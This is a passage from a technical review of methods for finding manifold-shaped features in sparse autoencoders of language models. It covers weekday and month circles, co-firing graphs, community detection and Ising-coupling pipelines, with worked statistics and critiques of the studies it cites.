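Their second result doesn't depend on a tight budget. When a point lies halfway between two perpendicular features, their version of the L1 loss makes each strength fall short by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of length $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ along the diagonal. Adding a feature in that direction reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty, so it lowers the loss even though the first two features already span the plane. This supports the first step of Engels and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't establish how many directions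 an SAE will add or how close together they will be. Dalili and Mahdavi also point out that it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

The weekday cluster has a simpler explanation. The days are seven words, and an SAE that gives each word its own feature will learn seven directions whether or not the model uses the circle as a whole. If those directions are evenly spaced on a centred circle, neighbouring days are just close enough to link. Four seasons arranged the same way would not link, because neighbouring seasons would have a cosine of zero.

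### What the search found

Engels and colleagues clustered the roughly 25,000 features of a public SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2. They looked at about 500 of the 1,000 clusters by eye and picked out three circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. They trained their own SAEs for Mistral 7B, with 65,536 features each. Clustering the one for layer 8 gave about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 features. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

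Engels and colleagues had already identified the GPT-2 circles by hand when they checked how the two indices ranked them. Among all 1,000 clusters, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Three clusters picked at random would almost never all rank that high, so the indices are informative. But 25 of the top 28 clusters were something else, and the result for months depends on how the scores are combined. When they ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the better of the two positions, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. The indices can shorten the list of clusters, but a person still has to read through it.

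A person also chose which principal components to plot, usually the second and third. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more multi-dimensional features. The clustering may be too weak, most multi-dimensional concepts may need more than two dimensions, people may fail to recognise some of the high-scoring shapes, or there may not be many to find.

The clusters may also be incomplete. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features of the Mistral SAE because they respond to the names of months. On those tokens, the 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the 77 features' total strength. The response to months therefore seems to be diluted across many features rather than arranged in a ring with one feature per month.

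### Interventions on the circles

A circle in a plot doesn't have to play any role in what a model computes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports ordered circles of days and months in small autoencoders trained on text statistics, where principal components of the data alone show circular structure. Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so its circles couldn't be tested this way.

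The main intervention had three steps:

1. Record the activations at the day or month token and keep their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to a circle, using the known labels. Day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, should land on $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$.
3. Move the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.

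If the circle carries information about the day, the model should now answer as though the prompt had named the other day. Engels and colleagues measured this with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted the target answer's logit from the original answer's and averaged the result over 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions per layer. In early layers, moving the activation around the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from the other prompt, and usually better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month information to the last token. In Mistral, the researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

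These circles were fitted using labelled prompts, not found with an SAE. Only one experiment tested a circle found by clustering, the weekday circle from layer 8 of Mistral. Engels and colleagues took the plane from the cluster's second and third principal components and used labels only to fit a circle within it. At layer 8, this circle gave an average logit difference of −2.01, against −2.58 for the fully supervised circle (more negative is better), so its effect was about a fifth weaker. When they applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still gave −2.32, while the supervised one had almost no effect (0.03). The SAE may have found a more stable plane, although this is a single comparison on one task. They did not run this test on the months and years found by clustering.

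### Whether the days form a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days and months in their plots sat at the corners of polygons with nothing between them. To test whether intermediate times could fall in the gaps, they recorded activations at layer 30 of Mistral for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". Activations for the early phrases shifted towards the previous day, and those for the late phrases shifted towards the next. Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

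In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reached a different conclusion after testing Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main results are for Llama. When each weekday was paired with 22 clock times, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering an activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, but steering it along the part of the difference between late and early times that lay off the ring changed the prediction by an hour or two.

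They also moved layer-2 activations around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. In about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly, which may help explain why results from earlier experiments in late layers looked continuous.

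The weekday circle is thus probably better described as seven states in circular order, close to the heptagon in the table above. The intervention results still stand, since the interventions only moved activations from one day's position to another's. But other words may occupy some of the gaps. In Mistral's clusters, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues studied only the names of the seven days, so their results don't rule this out.

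### Density-based clustering

Unlike spectral clustering, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It groups points that lie in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by a group called Team Steer, describes the clusters HDBSCAN found in the decoder directions of public SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, using cosine similarity.

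Clustering left over 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about 65% even in the best layer of GPT-2. One of the remaining clusters, from layer 5 of GPT-2, had eight features for days of the week and the word "yesterday". When plotted, their directions formed the same kind of curved arrangement that Engels and colleagues had found in layer 7, so the weekday cluster doesn't depend on one algorithm or one layer.

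The other examples are mostly families of related words. A cluster in layer 0 had 17 features for compass directions, including four for north and five for west, which covered variants such as "North" and "northern". Another had five features for different uses of the word "side", and a third had 11 connected with cooking. Nothing suggests that the "side" and cooking clusters are manifolds. Features can have similar directions because they are near-duplicates or share a topic, so each cluster still needs a test of its shape. The post shows selected examples and gives no count of interpretable clusters.

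### Features with nearly perpendicular directions

Bhalla and colleagues object that features of the same manifold don't need to have similar directions. In compact capture, the directions may be nearly perpendicular. They argue that in tiling, features for neighbouring regions may also point in quite different directions.

The objection is right for compact capture. The theorem that guarantees compact capture of a circle requires every pair of directions in the dictionary to have a cosine below 1/3 in absolute value. If an SAE met that condition, the 0.5 threshold would remove every link and leave each feature in its own group. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which looks for shared subspaces instead of small angles. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because any $k$ independent directions span a $k$-dimensional space, whether or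 not they belong together.

The objection is too strong for tiling. If one feature fires at each point and rebuilds it with an error of at most half the point's length, the feature's direction must be within 30° of the point. At the border between two tiles, both features' directions are within 30° of the same point, so they are at most 60° apart and their cosine is at least 0.5. Tiling this accurate therefore produces the chain of similar directions that the method needs, and features on opposite sides of a circle can join the same cluster through those in between.

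Dilution is harder to judge. When several features fire together, none has to point at the manifold by itself, and a feature for the last digit of a year may have little in common with one for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to separate the features of three manifolds and that measures based on firing did better, but they compared only the top three features of each manifold. If they chose those features with the greedy procedure they use elsewhere, which favours directions that add something new, one would expect low cosine similarities.

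*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers geometric structure for months and colours from feature strengths alone, using twelve features for the months. Directions therefore aren't necessary for finding such structure, though they may still carry information about it.

Engels and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of evidence by weighting each link between features by the larger of their cosine similarity and their Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Features that shatter a manifold almost never fire together, but each has neighbours that point in a similar direction, so the cosine similarity would link them. Perpendicular features that capture a manifold compactly often fire on the same tokens, so the Jaccard similarity could link them.

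## Graphs of features that fire together

Affinities based on firing, such as the Jaccard similarity, define a graph in which each feature is a node and each strong affinity between two features is a link. The groups to look for are communities, sets of nodes more strongly linked to one another than to the rest of the graph.

Researchers build these graphs in five steps:

1. Choose a window, the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. It can be a token, a sentence, a block of a few hundred tokens or a whole document.
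2. Record which features fire in each window, usually ignoring very weak firings.
3. Count the windows in which both features of a pair fire, and turn the counts into an affinity.
4. Prune the graph by dropping weak links, since nearly every pair has some small affinity.
5. Split what remains into communities.

### Four affinities on one table

Suppose one feature responds to Monday and another to Tuesday, and someone counts their firings in 10,000 blocks of text. The numbers here are invented.

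| | Tuesday fires | Tuesday silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday fires | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Monday silent | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Call the four inner cells $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$, reading along the rows. With blocks in place of tokens, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{60}{140} = 0.43.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is zero when the features fire independently and negative when they avoid each other:

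$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 9900 \cdot 100 \cdot 9900}} = 0.60.$$

The numbers under the root are the four totals in the margins. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)} = \log_2 \frac{0.006}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 5.9 \text{ bits},$$

so the two features fire together 60 times as often as independent ones would. Mutual information averages the same logarithm over all four cells, weighted by their probabilities. It comes to only 0.034 bits here, because a feature that is silent 99% of the time carries little information (its entropy $H$ is 0.081 bits). Normalised mutual information corrects for this:

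$$\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}} = \frac{0.034}{0.081} = 0.41.$$

The next table compares this pair with three others and adds the overlap coefficient, which divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature.

| Pair, over 10,000 windows | Joint count | Overlap | Jaccard | Phi | PMI (bits) | Normalised MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday, in blocks | 60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 5.9 | 0.41 |
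| Monday and an unrelated feature that fires in 90% of blocks | 90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two unrelated features that each fire in 90% of blocks | 8,100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday and Tuesday, on single tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ | 0.002 |

Raw counts link Monday more strongly to the feature that fires almost everywhere than to Tuesday. Jaccard similarity corrects this in the second row, but in the third row it gives two unrelated features the highest Jaccard score in the table. Phi and both forms of mutual information handle both rows correctly. But none of these affinities is reliable when counts are very small. Two features that each fire once, in the same block, get the maximum score of 1 for Jaccard, phi and normalised mutual information, and 13.3 bits of PMI, so a graph also needs a minimum number of firings.

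The last row matters most for manifolds. The Monday and Tuesday features are pieces of the shattered circle of days, and they never fire on the same token. But chance predicts only one joint firing in 10,000 tokens, so zero is hardly different. A larger corpus would make it certain that the features fire together less often than chance predicts, but phi would still be −0.01. PMI does reflect the difference, but by giving the pair the weakest possible link. A co-firing graph with a window of one token therefore has no direct links between the pieces of a shattered manifold.

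### Louvain and Leiden

The simplest way to get communities is to take every connected piece of the pruned graph, but then one stray link merges two groups. Community detection algorithms tolerate a few stray links. Many of them maximise modularity, which compares the links inside communities with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{S_c}{2W}\right)^2\right].$$

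Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $S_c$ is the sum of the total link weights of the nodes in $c$. The squared term is the share of weight expected inside $c$ if the links were rearranged at random while each node's total link weight stayed the same.

The Louvain algorithm starts with each node in its own community and moves nodes into neighbouring communities as long as this raises modularity. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. Sometimes a node that held a community together moves away, leaving the rest of that community disconnected. The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement stage that can split communities before merging them, and it guarantees that every community is connected (*Predicting the Biological Classification of Cell-Cycle Regulated Genes of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, 2022).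 *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018), which introduced the Leiden algorithm, found that it was faster than Louvain on six real networks and produced better partitions.

A partition that is better in this sense does not necessarily match known categories more closely. In the study of yeast genes, Leiden's communities matched the genes' known functions less closely than Louvain's did.

### Lobes of co-firing features

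In *The Geometry of Concepts*, an early large-scale study that first appeared in October 2024, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through the model, taking up to four 256-token blocks from each. Two features counted as co-occurring if both fired with a strength above 1 somewhere in the same block. The researchers then grouped the features by spectral clustering, once with each of five affinities.

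With two clusters, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A third cluster mainly split the prose features between dialogue or short messages and scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain. They tested in two ways whether the lobes match the layout of the decoder directions:

- They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how much the two sets of labels had in common. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly shuffled labels.
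- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. On held-out features, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

Phi gave the closest match in both tests. These figures rule out chance, but they don't show the match is close. If both methods had split 16,000 features into two equal halves, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues also found that features with similar directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, more so in layer 12 than in layer 0. Direction and co-firing seem to carry overlapping information, so there is some reason to combine them. But a lobe with thousands of features is far too large to be a manifold of one concept.

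### Small groups that map out subspaces

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, looked for much smaller groups in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used single tokens as windows and Jaccard similarity as the affinity, and raised the threshold for a link until no connected piece of the graph had more than 200 features. In Gemma, the threshold at first rose very high because many features fired together on the marker that opens each text. They therefore excluded such markers from the counts.

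One group in layer 0 of GPT-2 contained eight features. When plotted, they formed a ring of weekdays much like the one Engels and colleagues had found by clustering directions. Seven of the features each fired on the tokens for one day, and these could not have been linked directly, for the reason given in the last row of the table. The eighth, which looked like a second Tuesday feature when viewed alone, linked the other seven because it fired alongside each of them when the day's name had no space in front of it.

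Finding a shattered manifold this way is partly luck. A similar group for months left out May because the SAE's feature for May wasn't linked to any other feature. The joint counts can't explain why the days appear in calendar order, since the count is zero for every pair of single-day features. The order presumably comes from the features' directions.

A group in layer 12 of Gemma is a better candidate for a continuous variable. It fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature is active in every such phrase, and others respond to phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature in "many of" and weaker in "almost all of". Another group, in GPT-2, has five features that fire at different distances from the start of the last part of a web address.

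Clarke and colleagues chose these cases by looking through plots, and they found the groups in Gemma generally less interpretable. In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, the corresponding group for amounts formed more distinct categories.

Clarke and colleagues also compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features and found that joint firings became rarer and groups smaller as the SAEs grew. Joint firings became rarer partly because larger SAEs have many more pairs of features. The number of features active per token levelled off at about 30, and if it stays constant, doubling the number of features in an SAE cuts the average pair's joint count to about a quarter. The team therefore also compared the counts with what would be expected if features fired independently, and found that pairs exceeding this expectation became less common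 too.

Group sizes are harder to compare across widths. The limit of 200 features is about a quarter of the smallest SAE but only 0.4% of the largest, so the threshold for a link differed between widths. A wider SAE may also divide a manifold into narrower tiles that fire together less often, in which case the graph loses the links that would have revealed the manifold. Even a real decline in group size would therefore not imply that wide SAEs contain fewer manifolds.

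### A graph with 814 communities

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, built a co-firing graph to study what a language model would learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. Single SAE features were too narrow for this, so they grouped the features first.

Their SAE had about 65,000 features and was trained on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B (layer 24 according to the main text, layer 20 according to the appendix). The window was a whole text sample. They computed the normalised mutual information for every pair of features and kept the top 1% of pairs as weighted links. They then ran the Leiden algorithm and discarded communities with fewer than four features, which left 814.

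A set of 65,000 features has more than two billion possible pairs, so keeping even 1% of those pairs would give a graph with about 21 million links, or 650 per feature on average. Mutual information also ignores the sign of a dependence, so two common features that rarely fire together can score as highly as two that often do.

The communities were useful for auditing data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues used them to predict which groups of features would become more or less active after training on the preference data, and the predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. One community covered Jewish and Christian scripture, doctrine and worship. This grouping helps describe a dataset, but nothing about it suggests a curve or a surface, and the audit didn't require one.

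### Communities that are not manifolds

Features can fire together for reasons other than representing the same manifold, often because they share a topic. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran Louvain on Jaccard similarities and found a community of 11 features for the programming language C++. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 documents contain C++, and that two features each fire in a random half of those and nowhere else. Their phi coefficient is 0.47 over all the documents but zero within the C++ ones, so the topic explains the entire correlation. For two features that each fire on a single day of the week, phi instead goes from almost zero over all tokens to −0.17 over tokens that name a day, assuming all seven days are equally common. Ising couplings extend this check by controlling for all the other features at once.

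In a less clear-cut example from the same study, a community of 24 features covers two names, "Allen" and "Adams". Correlated concepts may also cause problems earlier, when the SAE is trained. In experiments with synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that an SAE clearly recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence was below a threshold. Above that threshold, the nodes of the graph may themselves be mixtures of true features.

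Shared syntax can also create a community. Clarke and colleagues found a group in Gemma that fires on possessive endings, with different features for named people, generic people such as "the defendant" and inanimate things such as "the valve". Between these cases, the activation strengths shift gradually from one feature to another, which looks like a continuous variable. Clarke and colleagues instead interpret the mixtures as the model's ambiguity between categories. Gradual shifts are therefore weak evidence of a continuous variable on their own. The evidence is stronger if the features line up with a quantity that can be measured separately, such as the position of a character in a web address.

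Parent–child relations are easier to recognise. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a "fleshy fruit" feature would fire whenever a "grape" feature does, but not the other way round. If the parent fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and the child on 100 of those 1,000, the overlap coefficient is 1 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.1. A large gap between these scores suggests a hierarchy, though a feature that fires on almost every token also produces a large gap. Phi separates the two cases because it is 0.30 for the fruit and grape pair and zero for the unrelated feature in the earlier table.

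For a continuous variable, each feature's strength should rise and fall smoothly as the value changes. Features for nearby values should overlap, while those for distant values should rarely or never fire together. Checking this requires varying the value while keeping the topic and the sentence nearly fixed. Periodic features, such as those for the last digit of a year, would still break the pattern.

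Bhalla and colleagues compared affinities on the top three features of each manifold. The probability that one feature fires given that another does separated the manifolds about as cleanly as Ising couplings, while the correlation between firing strengths failed to separate them. But features that fire almost everywhere easily distort conditional probability, as the 0.90 in the overlap column shows.

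### How the window changes the result

With a window of one token, two features are linked only if they fire on the same token. This favours parent–child relations, shared syntax and overlapping tiles. A window of a sentence or paragraph also links features for values that people mention together, as in "open Monday to Friday", so it can join the pieces of a shattered manifold. But it links those features to ones for opening hours and shops too. Over whole documents, topic and genre probably account for most of the links.

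Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve varied the size of the text window while keeping the features fixed in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026). They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model, removed features for punctuation and generic prose, and built Jaccard graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. A feature counted as present in a larger unit if it fired in any sentence there. The paragraph and sentence graphs matched the book's chapters and subchapters best. One likely reason the larger units did worse is that a book has few chapters, so many features have the same record of presence and absence. The match isn't fully independent evidence, because they had chosen which features to keep partly by how strongly each one concentrated in particular chapters.

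Even the sentence-level graph recovered topics. A larger window can therefore connect features for different days that never fire on the same token, but it also adds many links unrelated to the circle of days.

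## Grouping features by Ising couplings

A graph based on joint firing links features that merely share a topic, but not the pieces of a shattered manifold, because those pieces never fire on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues tried to fix both problems by using the coupling in an Ising model as the affinity instead.

### Fields and couplings

Physicists devised the Ising model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with or against the others. Neuroscientists later applied it to nerve cells, which fire or stay silent, and the same description fits SAE features. Let $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ fires on a token and $-1$ if it doesn't. The model assigns each firing pattern $s$ the probability

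$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ reflects how often feature $i$ fires regardless of the others. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The formula is easier to read from the position of a single feature. Given the states of all the others, the log odds that feature $i$ fires are

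$$\log\frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j.$$

When feature $j$ switches from silent to firing, the log odds that feature $i$ fires change by $4J_{ij}$, so a coupling of 1 multiplies the odds by about 55.

Suppose features A and B each couple to a third feature, C, with strength 1, and there are no fields and no coupling between A and B. A and C have a correlation of $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, as do B and C. A and B have a correlation of $\tanh(1)^2 = 0.58$, nearly as high as the phi coefficient of 0.60 for Monday and Tuesday in the earlier table. But once we know the state of C, knowing the state of A doesn't help us predict B. A graph built from couplings would link A and B only to C, while one built from correlations would also link them to each other.

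If the other features don't matter for a pair, its coupling comes directly from the four cells of the table:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

This gives 1.48 for Monday and Tuesday in blocks of text. It gives exactly zero for Monday and the unrelated feature that fires in 90% of blocks, because the field accounts for how often that feature fires.

For Gaussian variables, partial correlations also measure the dependence between two variables given all the others. Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model because SAE codes are mostly zeros and never negative, so a Gaussian model would describe them badly. But the Ising model ignores how strongly a feature fires.

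### What conditioning removes

Bhalla and colleagues want to separate features that fire together because they represent the same manifold from features that fire together because their concepts often occur together. Ising couplings make a slightly different distinction, between dependence that the SAE's other features explain and dependence that they don't. SAE features hardly affect one another, because the encoder computes them in parallel from the same activation and they interact only when they compete for a place in a sparsity budget. A "direct" dependence between two features therefore means only that the other features don't explain it.

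In the earlier example, two features each fire in a random half of the C++ documents. If the SAE also has a feature that fires on every C++ document, the coupling between the first two is zero. Without that feature, their coupling is 0.90, although they have only the topic in common, so the method can only remove the influence of topics that the SAE represents.

Including other features can also reveal a link that is hard to detect from a pair's joint counts. Suppose seven features, one per weekday, each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and no two fire together. If Monday and Tuesday fired independently, they would fire together on one token on average, so observing none is weak evidence of a link. The formula above would give minus infinity, but adding half a count to each cell gives only $-0.18$. Now add a general feature that fires on all 700 weekday tokens. Among those tokens, independent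 firing would produce about 14 joint firings of Monday and Tuesday, and the same calculation gives $-0.92$. Phi over all tokens is $-0.01$ in both cases. An Ising model can therefore connect pieces of a shattered manifold that a co-firing graph misses, especially if the SAE has a feature for the whole concept.

### From codes to candidate manifolds

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run many activations through the SAE and reduce each code to a pattern of $+1$ and $-1$.
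2. Fit the fields and couplings to these patterns.
3. Take the absolute value of every coupling and use the Louvain algorithm to divide the features into communities.
4. Keep the communities whose principal-component spectrum drops sharply after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

In step 2, the exact likelihood is out of reach because $Z$ is a sum over every possible firing pattern. Even 512 features have about $10^{154}$ patterns. Pseudo-likelihood avoids the sum by asking how well the model predicts each feature from all the others:

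$$\ell = \sum_t \sum_i \log p\big(s_i^{(t)} \mid \text{all other features on token } t\big).$$

Each term follows from the log odds above, so the fit amounts to one logistic regression per feature, with $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$ enforced throughout.

A regularisation penalty keeps the fit from treating every accident in the data as a coupling. Bhalla and colleagues set its strength with the extended Bayesian information criterion, following a procedure called IsingFit. For a regression with $m$ non-zero couplings, $c$ features and $n$ tokens, the criterion is

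$$-2\ell_i + m \ln n + 2\gamma m \ln(c-1),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the part of the pseudo-likelihood that belongs to feature $i$. Lower values are better, and Bhalla and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.5$. With a million tokens and 32,768 features, a coupling has to raise $\ell_i$ by about 12 to be worth including.

That threshold is hard for negative couplings to reach. If two features would fire together $\lambda$ times by chance but never do, a negative coupling can raise $\ell_i$ by only about $\lambda$. In an SAE with 32,768 features of which 64 fire per token, the average feature fires on one token in 512. Two such features would fire together by chance about four times in a million tokens, so the fit would need more than three million tokens to detect a negative coupling between them. For two features that each fire on one token in 10,000, it would need about 1.6 billion. A general feature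 for the concept greatly reduces the number of tokens needed, but without one, large SAEs could easily contain shattered manifolds whose negative couplings the fit never detects.

Scale is also a problem. The SAEs in the synthetic benchmark have 512 features and 130,816 possible couplings, but fitting every feature of the Llama SAE that Bhalla and colleagues searched would involve about 537 million couplings.

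Step 4 could also reject a perfectly tiled circle if the check uses feature strengths, whereas a check on the partial reconstructions would accept it. The paper's appendix describes the check as a gap in the spectrum of a group's code vectors, which are the feature strengths. Suppose eight features tile a circle and fire one at a time with equal strength. Their strengths then have seven equally large principal components and no gap. If neighbouring features overlap and rebuild the circle perfectly, the first two components still explain only 43% of the variance in the strengths. The partial reconstructions from the same features lie exactly on a circle, so two components explain all of their variance.

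### The signs of the couplings

Bhalla and colleagues expect each way of dividing a manifold to leave its own pattern of signs. In compact capture, the same few features fire at every point, so their couplings should be positive. In shattering, the features exclude one another, so the couplings should be negative. Dilution should produce a mixture, with positive couplings between features for the same region and negative ones between features for distant regions. They summarise the signs in one number, the signed cohesion $\rho$. Take a group of $g$ features, in which $n_+$ pairs have a positive coupling and $n_-$ pairs have a negative one. The signed cohesion is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs in the group:

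$$\rho = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{g(g-1)/2}.$$

It runs from $-1$ to $+1$. Given a threshold $\tau$ and a manifold with embedding dimension $k$, a group counts as

- capture, if it has about $k$ features and $\rho \ge \tau$;
- shattering, if it has far more than $k$ features and $\rho \le -\tau$;
- dilution, if it has far more than $k$ features and $|\rho| < \tau$.

These definitions leave out large groups with mostly positive couplings, which a shared topic might well produce. They also count a coupling of zero as neither positive nor negative, so a penalty that sets many couplings to zero moves $\rho$ towards the range for dilution.

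A more basic difficulty is that even a little overlap makes a coupling positive. If two features each fire on one token in 512, and the rest of the SAE carries no information about the concept, their coupling is positive once they share more than about one in 512 of their firings. Neighbouring tiles will usually overlap more than that. The table gives $\rho$ for features arranged in a ring, assuming overlapping pairs have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones.

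| Features in the ring | $\rho$ if each overlaps only its nearest neighbours | $\rho$ if each overlaps two neighbours on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| 12 | −0.64 | −0.27 |
| 24 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

Twenty-four features with wide overlap look more "shattered" than eight with narrow overlap. So $\rho$ depends heavily on group size, and using it to compare groups of different sizes would be risky.

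Features can also exclude each other without tiling a manifold. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire when a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not fire on the word "short" if "short" has its own feature. The two features may then have a negative coupling, which counts in favour of grouping them because the pipeline ignores the signs of couplings when it forms communities.

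### Tests on synthetic data

On the benchmark with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues fitted the couplings for SAEs with different TopK budgets. If the couplings recover the manifolds, the coupling matrix should have blocks of strong values within each manifold and weak values elsewhere. The blocks were clean at budgets of about 8 to 16. At larger budgets they broke into fragments, which is expected if many features cover each manifold redundantly.

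The blocks were also weak at small budgets, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Bhalla and colleagues associate small budgets with tiling and argue elsewhere in the paper that shattering yields well-defined communities. They attribute the weak result to features at small budgets serving several manifolds at once. That may be right, but then the benchmark lacks the clean shattering the theory describes and offers little evidence that negative couplings can find a manifold.

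Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested a closely related method. Their synthetic data has 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in a space of 128 dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions, unlike in the benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues. Each sample is the sum of points from four of these shapes. The data comes in two versions, one where concepts occur independently and one where some tend to occur together. They trained a TopK SAE and grouped its features by partial correlation and, separately, with ValuePCA, which also relies on firing statistics. They measured how much of each concept's contribution the best-matching unit or group could reconstruct. For comparison, they also trained a block-sparse featurizer, whose basic units are small blocks of directions instead of single directions.

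| Method | Mean $R^2$, independent concepts | Mean $R^2$, correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping helped a lot when the concepts were independent. When they were correlated, ValuePCA lost most of its advantage over single features, while partial correlation lost only 0.06. This is the best available support for the claim that conditioning on other features helps avoid grouping features that co-occur by accident. The support is indirect because partial correlation uses the Gaussian model, which Bhalla and colleagues consider unsuitable for SAE codes. Fitting an Ising model might work better.

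### Five affinities on nine features

To choose an affinity for language models, Bhalla and colleagues took three labelled manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperature) and selected the three most relevant features for each. They then calculated five affinities for every pair:

- the cosine similarity of the decoder directions
- the probability that one feature fires given that the other does
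- the Pearson correlation between firing strengths
- pointwise mutual information
- the Ising coupling

A good affinity should be high within each set of three and low between sets. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the sets most cleanly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not separate them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on which features fire together rather than on their directions.

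An affinity that separates the nine features perfectly could still be useless on the full SAE. The nine features form 36 pairs, 9 within a manifold and 27 between manifolds. A random affinity would almost never rank all nine within-manifold pairs first, so a clean separation is unlikely to be luck. But on the full SAE, the affinity has to pick out each feature's two partners from 32,767 candidates. If only one unrelated pair in 1,000 scored as high as a true pair, each feature would have about 33 false partners alongside its two true ones.

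The comparison also doesn't test the main reason for using an Ising model, which is that its couplings remove indirect dependence between features. Colours, weekdays and temperatures aren't closely related, so there was probably little indirect dependence to remove, and conditional probability, which removes none, did about as well. A harder test would include features for related topics, such as weekdays, months and opening hours.

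### The groups found in Llama-3.1-8B

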